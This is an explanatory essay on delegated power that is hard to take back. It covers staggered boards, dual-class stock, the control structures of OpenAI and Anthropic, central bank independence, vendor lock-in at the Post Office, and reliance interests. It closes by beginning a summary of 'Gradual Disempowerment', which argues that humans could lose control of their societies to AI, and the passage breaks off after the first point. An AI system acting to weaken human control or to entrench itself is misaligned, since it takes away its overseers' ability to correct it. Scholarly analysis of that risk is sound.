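Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian made the best-known case against staggered boards in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). They studied 92 hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if shareholders couldn't get around it by removing directors without cause or adding seats. Such a board raised the target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 percent. No bidder won control of such a board through elections. They estimated that effective staggered boards reduced target shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent.

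That sample leaves out companies that never received a hostile bid. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), by Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, covers public companies in general from 1995 to 2002. Companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. The gap was larger when the staggered board was established in the charter, which shareholders can't amend without the directors, than when it was established in the bylaws, which they can amend alone.

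Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe objected that weak companies might be more likely to adopt staggered boards. They followed the same companies over time instead of comparing different ones, using data from 1978 onward. In a 2013 draft, they reported that a company's value tended to rise after it adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. The more cautious version they published in 2017, *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, found no evidence that staggered boards reduced value on average. It did find a positive relation between staggered boards and value at companies that invest heavily in research or depend on long relationships with customers and suppliers. Directors of such companies may be more willing to start a ten-year project if shareholders can't dismiss them in the second year.

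Both sides have looked for cases in which companies didn't choose their own rules. Cohen and Charles Wang used the Airgas litigation, in which one court weakened staggered boards and a higher court soon reversed the ruling. Share price movements suggested that staggered boards reduce value, but Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov found that the result depended on a few very small companies. In 1990 Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Wang found that the law raised the value of these companies, mainly the innovative ones.

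The average effect of staggered boards on company value is therefore uncertain and probably differs by type of company. It is much clearer that they make directors harder to remove. Both camps accept this, since Cremers and his co-authors defend staggered boards because they protect directors from shareholders. The dispute is about whether that protection leaves shareholders better off.

Large investors have mostly sided with Bebchuk. A project he ran at Harvard from 2011 to 2014 helped persuade about 100 large American companies to return to annual elections.

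### Ten votes a share

A staggered board delays a voting majority from replacing the directors, but dual-class shares can keep outside shareholders from ever holding a majority of the votes. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public and gives its founders shares with more votes, usually ten.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founders own 100 with ten votes each, and the public owns 900 with one vote each. The founders then have 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53 percent, although they own 10 percent of the company. They can elect every director and defeat any attempt to remove one, even if every other shareholder votes against them.

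Founders with ten votes a share keep control as long as they own more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 percent. If the founders in the example sell 10 of their shares, and those shares become ordinary ones, the founders have 900 votes against the other shareholders' 910 and lose control. Issuing new voting shares to the public would also dilute the founders' voting power, so some companies issue shares with no votes.

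Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

Investors willingly buy shares in dual-class companies, and they seem to do well at first. In Ritter's figures, technology companies with dual-class shares were roughly 19 percentage points ahead of similar stocks three years after going public. Those with a single class of shares were 2.4 points behind. Investors may accept having no say over a founder they admire, especially if they can sell their shares when they change their minds.

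### Should founders' extra votes expire?

A founder who was the best person to run a company at 30 may not be at 65, and the children who inherit the shares may be worse at it. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that founders' extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. As with other sunset clauses, the people who want to keep the power would have to win a majority.

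Some evidence supports a time limit. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, using data from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. The finding is notable because Cremers defends staggered boards. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared more than 150 dual-class companies with and without an expiry date. Seven or more years after going public, companies without an expiry date traded at a significant discount to those with one.

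Neither comparison shows that the expiry date caused the difference. Founders who agree to a time limit may be more confident or more considerate of investors in other ways, and a company that survives nine years under its founder's control isn't typical.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon also point out, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), that nobody knows how many years a founder's control should last. A founder whose control is about to end might sell the company or take on too much risk. They prefer to end control on an event such as the founder's death, departure or sale of most of his shares. That would avoid an arbitrary date, but it wouldn't help shareholders whose founder stays on and gets worse at the job.

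The UK has relaxed its time limit on weighted votes. In 2021 its financial regulator allowed companies in the top tier of the London market to use them for up to five years, mainly to stop shareholders from removing a founder as a director. In 2024, to try to attract more companies, it removed the time limit for individuals and set a ten-year limit for institutions.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, so no shareholders could vote on its members. The four of six directors who wanted to remove Altman could do so without anyone else's consent.

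Altman was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, though neither group had any legal right to overrule the board. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left, although no outsider had the power to remove them. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products.

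In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director, while the investors who together own most of the company can't remove any.

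On paper, then, the nonprofit still has about as much control over who runs OpenAI as it had in 2023. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves or their close colleagues. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

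The agreement also lets the foundation's safety committee stop the release of an AI model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power may be more useful than the power to dismiss directors, because the committee can block one decision without starting a dispute over who runs the company. Employees are also less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed product than over a dismissed chief executive.

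### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and announced on November 20 that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). The company's structure divides almost all the power to choose directors between a trust and the seven founders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out the main terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of stock, Class T, that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Through a company of their own, the founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class carries any right to profits.

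The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). When the trust picks one of those four, the "designated" director, or removes that person without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a TechCrunch report.

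| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three trust directors | The trust | The trust |
| The "designated" trust director | The trust, or employees if a board committee objects | The trust, but a board committee can refer a removal without cause to employees |
| Three other directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | Shareholders, on the same terms |
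| Trustees | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |

Under section 141(k), when one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. The founders therefore can't use their 50.1 percent to remove the trust's directors, and the trust can't remove Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, from the board. A majority of the board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Altman, but he could stay on as a director.

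Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to withdraw a model from sale, and the founders want to keep selling it. The trustees can't order the withdrawal, because under the filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If their four directors side with the founders, the trustees can replace three of them. That makes the vote three to three, and the designated director decides. The trustees can try to replace that director too, but if the nominating committee objects, the employees choose. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

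The trust's majority therefore depends on one seat that it doesn't fully control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further, concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees could also side with the trustees, and a committee that refused a well-qualified candidate would have to explain the refusal to them.

Even an ordinary vacancy can end the trust's majority. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left the trust with three of the six directors, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

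Public shareholders have very little power to remove directors. Anthropic warns in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote," Lichtenberg reports. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general voting rights. Shareholders can't remove the trustees either. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that they can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the case. An investor who first bought shares in the public offering can't qualify before November 2027.

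The Class F share protects its holders better than ordinary dual-class stock would. The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding, which would leave them with about 2 percent. With dual-class stock at ten votes a share, that 2 percent would carry about 17 percent of the votes. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent regardless of how little its holders own or how many new shares the company issues.

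The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it ends when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, if a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders could keep control for decades under these rules, so Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to perpetual control largely applies.

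When the Class F share ceases to exist, public shareholders will gain the deciding vote on three seats, but the board will also become staggered, with three groups serving three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders could then remove those directors only for cause. The trust's power to elect the other four directors has no expiry date.

The trust is deliberately hard to change. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called the trust an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that let very large majorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to have less need to correct the trust's design and more at stake if someone weakened it.

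## Delegation made deliberately hard to revoke

A principal can be better off when it can't easily take power back. It may need other people to rely on a promise, and they won't if they can see that it will later want to break the promise and be free to do so. Giving the decision to someone the principal can't easily dismiss gives them more reason to believe the promise. Economists call this credible commitment, and their best-known example concerns inflation.

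### A promise nobody believes

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to live. The government announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses on the plain, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

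Inflation can work the same way. Workers and employers agree on wages for the year ahead based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheap relative to what companies charge, so companies hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. If everyone expected the inflation, wages already reflect it and unemployment doesn't change.

Suppose a government can choose inflation of either 2 or 6 percent, and unemployment is 5 percent when people predict inflation correctly. Inflation 4 points above expectations lowers unemployment by 2 points, and inflation 4 points below expectations raises it by 2. The government considers a point of unemployment as bad as three points of inflation, so it wants to minimize inflation plus three times unemployment. The last column is for a central banker who considers a point of unemployment as bad as a point of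 inflation.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Government's cost | Banker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 21 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 23 | 9 |

If the government promises 2 percent inflation and people believe it, breaking the promise reduces its loss from 17 to 15. If people expect 6 percent, the government again does better by choosing 6. People who understand this expect 6 percent whatever the government says, so the country gets 6 percent inflation with the same 5 percent unemployment it could have had at 2. Because the government is free to break its promise, its loss is 21 instead of 17.

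In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker in the table prefers 2 percent inflation whatever people expect, so people expect 2 percent and inflation is 2 percent. The loss falls back to 17, even by the government's own measure.

This works only if the banker is hard to dismiss. Once employers and workers have settled wages, the government would like to replace the banker with someone who will choose 6 percent inflation. If it could do that easily, people would expect 6 percent from the start, and appointing the banker would have achieved nothing.

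Alan Blinder, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, doubted that central bankers are much tempted to chase unsustainably low unemployment, because they can decide not to. Politicians facing an election are probably more tempted. President Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

### Trustees and instructed delegates

*Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, distinguishes two reasons for delegating. A principal that wants to save time or gain expertise needs a delegate who shares its aims and follows instructions. But if the principal is delegating to make a promise believable, it needs someone with different aims, who will refuse if the principal later asks them to break the promise. Majone calls this second kind of delegate a trustee.

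A central bank that cut interest rates whenever the finance minister asked would be a good instructed delegate but a useless trustee, because a trustee is supposed to use its own judgment. Judges are also trustees in this sense, so it was worrying that other California judges gave longer sentences once the campaign to recall Judge Persky began.

A trustee can also resist for bad reasons. It may be mistaken, or too close to the banks it supervises, and outsiders may not be able to tell its stubbornness from independence. This is a serious objection to any grant that is hard to revoke, including proposals to hand some decisions to AI systems permanently. The objection doesn't arise in the inflation example because everyone is assumed to know what the banker wants.

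### Terms, causes and trusts

Lawmakers usually protect a trustee with a long fixed term. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A new president would need about eight years to appoint a majority if every governor served a full term, but many leave early. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve nonrenewable eight-year terms, so they do not have to worry about reappointment.

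A long term offers an official little protection if someone can end it at will, so statutes often allow dismissal only "for cause", which generally means misconduct or inability to do the job. Control over its own money also protects an agency. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, so it doesn't face the pressure that appropriations committees put on NASA and the Pentagon.

Private law offers an even stronger device, the irrevocable trust. A mother who worries that she will spend her son's college fund can transfer it to a trustee, who then owns it for the son's benefit. She can't take it back if she later wants a new car. An ordinary power of attorney wouldn't protect the fund, because she could revoke that power.

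In many American states, a court can remove the trustee of an irrevocable trust for a serious breach of duty, or change the trust's terms when circumstances arise that the person who set it up didn't anticipate. That person can often end the trust if all the beneficiaries agree, but can't end it alone.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 percent a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which ranked near the bottom for independence, averaged about 8 percent. Countries with independent banks did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment.

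Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and the pattern may have another cause. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and voters who hate inflation may demand both an independent bank and stable prices. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation explains both the independence and the low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, using more countries and allowing for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation, found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries.

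A central bank's legal independence can also differ from its independence in practice. In a 1992 paper covering up to 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the rate at which central bank heads lost their jobs predicted inflation.

Changes within one country are more persuasive than comparisons between countries. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson found that before then, ordinary economic news changed how much inflation investors expected many years ahead, and that afterward it mostly didn't. Turkey's government instead tightened its control over the central bank. In March 2021 President Erdoğan dismissed his third governor since 2019, two days after a large rise in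 interest rates. The next governor cut rates, and inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

World energy and food prices were also rising at the time. Inflation also reached about 9 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Britain that year, although both had independent central banks, so independence doesn't prevent every burst of inflation. The evidence that it helps keep expectations steady seems stronger than the evidence for any particular effect on average inflation.

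### *Slaughter* and *Cook*

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about for-cause protection and reached opposite results.

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Six justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules and sues companies.

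The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

As in *Chadha*, the delegated power has outlived a condition Congress attached to it. Justice Gorsuch and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without the protection. Gorsuch repeated his point from the tariff case that Congress may have to override a veto to take the power back.

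Congress has some weaker options, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could require a quorum before an agency acts, which would let the Senate stop the agency by refusing to confirm anyone. It could also require more votes to approve an action than the president's party has seats on the agency. Both rules would limit a president's control, but they might leave the agency unable to act.

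In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the housing regulator, accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of having claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. She denies the charge. Trump called on social media for her resignation and, days later, announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while the litigation continues. They held that governors' protection against removal without cause is constitutional, that courts can review whether a president has cause, and that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Roberts wrote that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates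 to the job. The key issue is whether the governor is unfit or the president just wants someone more agreeable. The Court didn't fully define cause or decide whether Trump had it.

| Official | Can the president dismiss at will? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | Yes |
| Members of similar agencies that enforce laws or write binding rules | Probably |
| Federal Reserve governors | No; only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
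| Judges of the Tax Court and similar bodies | Undecided |

Roberts defended the exception by pointing to the country's early national banks, which presidents didn't control either. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. In *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

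History is a poor guide to where commitment is useful. A company that builds a gas pipeline must trust regulators to let it charge enough to recover the cost. Once the pipeline is built, a president could win votes by forcing the price down. The temptation is much the same with inflation, yet members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate pipelines, probably lost their protection from removal without cause in *Slaughter*.

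The *Cook* ruling left Trump room to try again to remove Cook. The White House set up a three-member "committee of inquiry", which includes Trump's top economic adviser, to recommend whether there is cause. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made and said Cook would not take part, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the hearing is due on December 14. If Trump fires her again, courts will have to decide how much "for cause" protects a governor who has had notice and a hearing.

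### No legislature can bind the next

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the commitment problem. A government willing to break a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the central bank alone.

The law mostly supports this objection. Under an old common-law rule, one legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its acts. In 2011, the UK Parliament passed a law that generally required two-thirds of all MPs to vote for an early election. On October 28, 2019, MPs voted 299 to 70 in favor of one, far short of the 434 votes required. The next day, the House of Commons passed a bill that needed only a simple majority and set an election date regardless of the 2011 law.

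American legislatures follow the same rule, within limits. In 1795, Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land to companies that had bribed its members, and the next legislature canceled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court agreed that a legislature can repeal its predecessor's laws but held that it couldn't take the land back from later buyers who had paid in good faith. A government may also owe damages for breaking a contract.

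Congress could remove the Federal Reserve governors' for-cause protection by an ordinary law. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court said that any change "must come from Congress, not the courts." The president can't make the change alone, but one who wanted control of interest rates would gladly sign the bill. The obstacle is getting a majority in the House and, usually, 60 votes in the Senate. Congress wouldn't need the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto, as it does when a president blocks the repeal of emergency powers.

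That arrangement answers McCallum's objection fairly well. No law makes the promise permanent, but it is believable because breaking it would require repealing a statute. That takes longer than a telephone call to the central bank, and investors can watch it happen.

Early American lawmakers gave the national bank independence but limited how long its charter would last. In 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States for twenty years and put private stockholders in charge of choosing its directors. It let the charter lapse in 1811, then created a Second Bank in 1816 after the country's finances had suffered. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of that bank's charter in 1832. Congress didn't create another central bank until 1913, after repeated financial panics for which Roberts partly blames Jackson. The government could take the power back, but it didn't put an adequate replacement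 in place. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927.

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann suggested another solution: let the government overrule the central bank, but make it lose something by doing so. In the inflation example, the government gains 2 points by breaking its promise. If it loses 3 points through delay and embarrassment when it overrules the bank, it leaves the bank alone in an ordinary year. It still overrules the bank in a crisis where doing so would spare it a loss of 10 points.

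In outline, British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used the power. Under rules like these, someone other than the delegate can still end or override a hard-to-revoke grant. Doing so has drawbacks that the principal would accept in a real emergency but not for a short-term gain.

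The EU's treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence, and changing them on this point takes the agreement of all 27 member states. If the bank made a lasting mistake that hurt most of Europe, a single government could keep the others from changing the bank's mandate.

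## How dependence defeats a legal right to take power back

Power can also become hard to take back without anyone intending it. Suppose a city hires a company to run its payroll and can end the contract on 90 days' notice. In the first year, the city's own payroll clerks leave. By the third year, the company keeps all the records in its own format, the city's pension fund takes its figures straight from the company's system, and no rival could take over in less than a year. The city still has the legal right to give notice, but if it did, it would have no way to pay its employees once the 90 days ran out.

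OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023, when it lawfully dismissed Sam Altman and the employees it needed threatened to leave with him.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

In July 1999 the UK's state-owned Post Office signed a contract with Fujitsu for Horizon, the computer system its branches use for sales and accounts. Horizon reported cash shortfalls that often didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches, and in 2024 Parliament overturned the convictions. The BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* reports that the Post Office has wanted a different supplier since 2012 but has since spent more than £600 million extending Fujitsu's contract.

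Part of the trouble was the original deal, which did not give the Post Office ownership of the code for the core of Horizon. In May 1999 the Treasury warned Prime Minister Tony Blair that whoever owned the rights "would be in a strong position to drive a costly settlement" if the Post Office ever wanted to leave. The Post Office also couldn't inspect the part of the software that processed transactions, so it accepted Fujitsu's assurances that the system worked. Leaving would therefore have been expensive, and the Post Office lacked the information it needed to see that it should leave.

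The table lists some of the extensions. The figures come from the BBC, Data Center Dynamics' *UK Post Office wasted 31m on failed cloud migration* and two Post Office notices, *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) and *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025).

| Extension | Price | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, for at least four years | £107 million | A replacement by IBM failed after costing £40 million |
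| 2021, to 2024 | £42 million | Horizon still had no replacement |
| April 2023 to March 2024, data centers and network only | £16.5 million | A move to Amazon's cloud failed after costing £31 million |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | £63 million | The Post Office's in-house replacement was late |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | £41 million | A new supplier could not take over in time |

The contract always had an end date, so Fujitsu's role would have lapsed if nobody had acted, as a power does under a sunset clause. But the branches would then have had no system to trade with. A minister told the House of Lords in 2025 that removing Fujitsu immediately would mean shutting every local post office.

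In November 2025 the Post Office said it couldn't "simply hand this system over to another supplier" because Horizon combines five systems, including banking, mail and government services, and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. A quick change would also have risked losing knowledge that Fujitsu's staff had and the Post Office's did not.

The Post Office's in-house replacement for Horizon went badly too. Government reviewers rated it "currently unachievable," and its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office then abandoned it and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

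In 2026 the Post Office hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to take over Horizon while other companies help build its successor. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* describes a transfer of "knowledge, ways of working and key people" to Accenture. Fujitsu will stay until the parties agree on an exit date, and sources told the BBC that its contract could run until 2028, according to *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

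Any supplier would have charged to run the system, so the £600 million wasn't all wasted. The Post Office also managed its replacement projects poorly, so Fujitsu's control of the code doesn't fully explain the dependence. The yearly choice between staying and leaving helps explain why it lasted. Another year with Fujitsu cost about £40 million to £60 million, while leaving cost several hundred million and might fail, so staying looked cheaper each year even as the total grew.

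The Post Office may also be starting to depend on Accenture. In February 2026 it gave the firm a separate £54 million contract for back-office systems without a competition, according to The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*. The Post Office said only Accenture could do the work while safely keeping the services running.

### Reliance interests and DACA

People who had no part in setting up an arrangement may also depend on it. American courts sometimes require a federal agency to consider these "reliance interests" before it changes policy.

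The leading recent case concerns Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2012. The program let people who had come to the United States illegally as children apply for two years' protection from deportation, with permission to work. About 700,000 people received it. In September 2017 the Trump administration decided to end the program. The government would accept no new applications, people whose protection ran out within six months could renew once, and everyone else's protection would expire on schedule.

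In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the department had ended DACA unlawfully. The department had concluded that the work permits and other benefits were illegal, but it hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. It had also ignored people's reliance on DACA. The Court held that an agency must assess whether people have relied on a policy and how strongly, and weigh that reliance against its reasons for the change.

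Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, quotes Chief Justice Roberts's examples of how people had relied on DACA. Recipients had started degrees, careers and businesses, bought homes and had children. Ending the program would also affect their families, their schools and the employers who had spent time and money training them. Roberts suggested that the department might have allowed a longer wind-down so that people could rearrange their lives. The government and Justice Clarence Thomas replied that DACA provided only temporary benefits and no lasting rights. Roberts thought that these limits might weaken a claim of reliance, but that the agency had to consider the question first.

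The ruling left the government free to end DACA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the department could have satisfied the Court by explaining in writing why enforcing immigration law outweighed the recipients' interests. But the litigation had already taken almost three years. The department narrowed the program in July 2020 but had not ended it when the administration left office in January 2021.

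This protection is fair to people who planned their lives around a government decision. It also makes a policy harder to withdraw the longer it lasts and the more people use it. A SCOTUSblog article warned that the Court's logic could have "dramatic implications" and gave the example of the marijuana industry, which operates openly in several states despite federal law. Under that logic, an administration that wanted to enforce the law might first have to weigh the industry's reliance on years of non-enforcement.

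### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A principal that takes back a task must be able to do it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of whether doctors who use AI during colonoscopies become worse at doing them without it.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. The clinics then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without, depending on the date. A study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months afterward. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

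Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4 percent when they worked without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study can't show that the software caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but not statistically significantly. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382, so the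 doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors work after AI is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

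| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, and that the effect may fade once the software is gone.

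The Norwegian result is more relevant to taking a task back, and it is fairly reassuring. But the experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All 13 doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study covers doctors who learned with AI from the start, who may have no earlier skill to return to.

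### The order to stop using Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and others that relied more heavily on Claude had six months to stop.

Some civilian agencies switched from Claude within days. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was almost a year old, and the health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These agencies already had alternatives because the government had signed cheap deals with several AI companies in 2025. Switching was also relatively easy because their employees mostly used Claude as an assistant and could type the same questions into a different chatbot.

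The Pentagon had a harder job because Claude had been the only leading model on its classified networks and contractors had built it into their own software. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply those networks. But the Pentagon still had to install and approve the new models, and contractors had to rework and retest their tools. In March, a Pentagon memo allowed exemptions beyond the six months for critical work with no viable alternative.

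The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which threatened its business with defense contractors, and Anthropic sued. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the order and the label because they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. She said the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it no longer trusted the company. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

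The lawsuits were about how far the government could go in punishing a supplier, and no one seriously doubted its right to change suppliers. The six months and the exemptions were concessions made because the government depended on the supplier in practice.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies in a similar way, without ever deciding to hand it over. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

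1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
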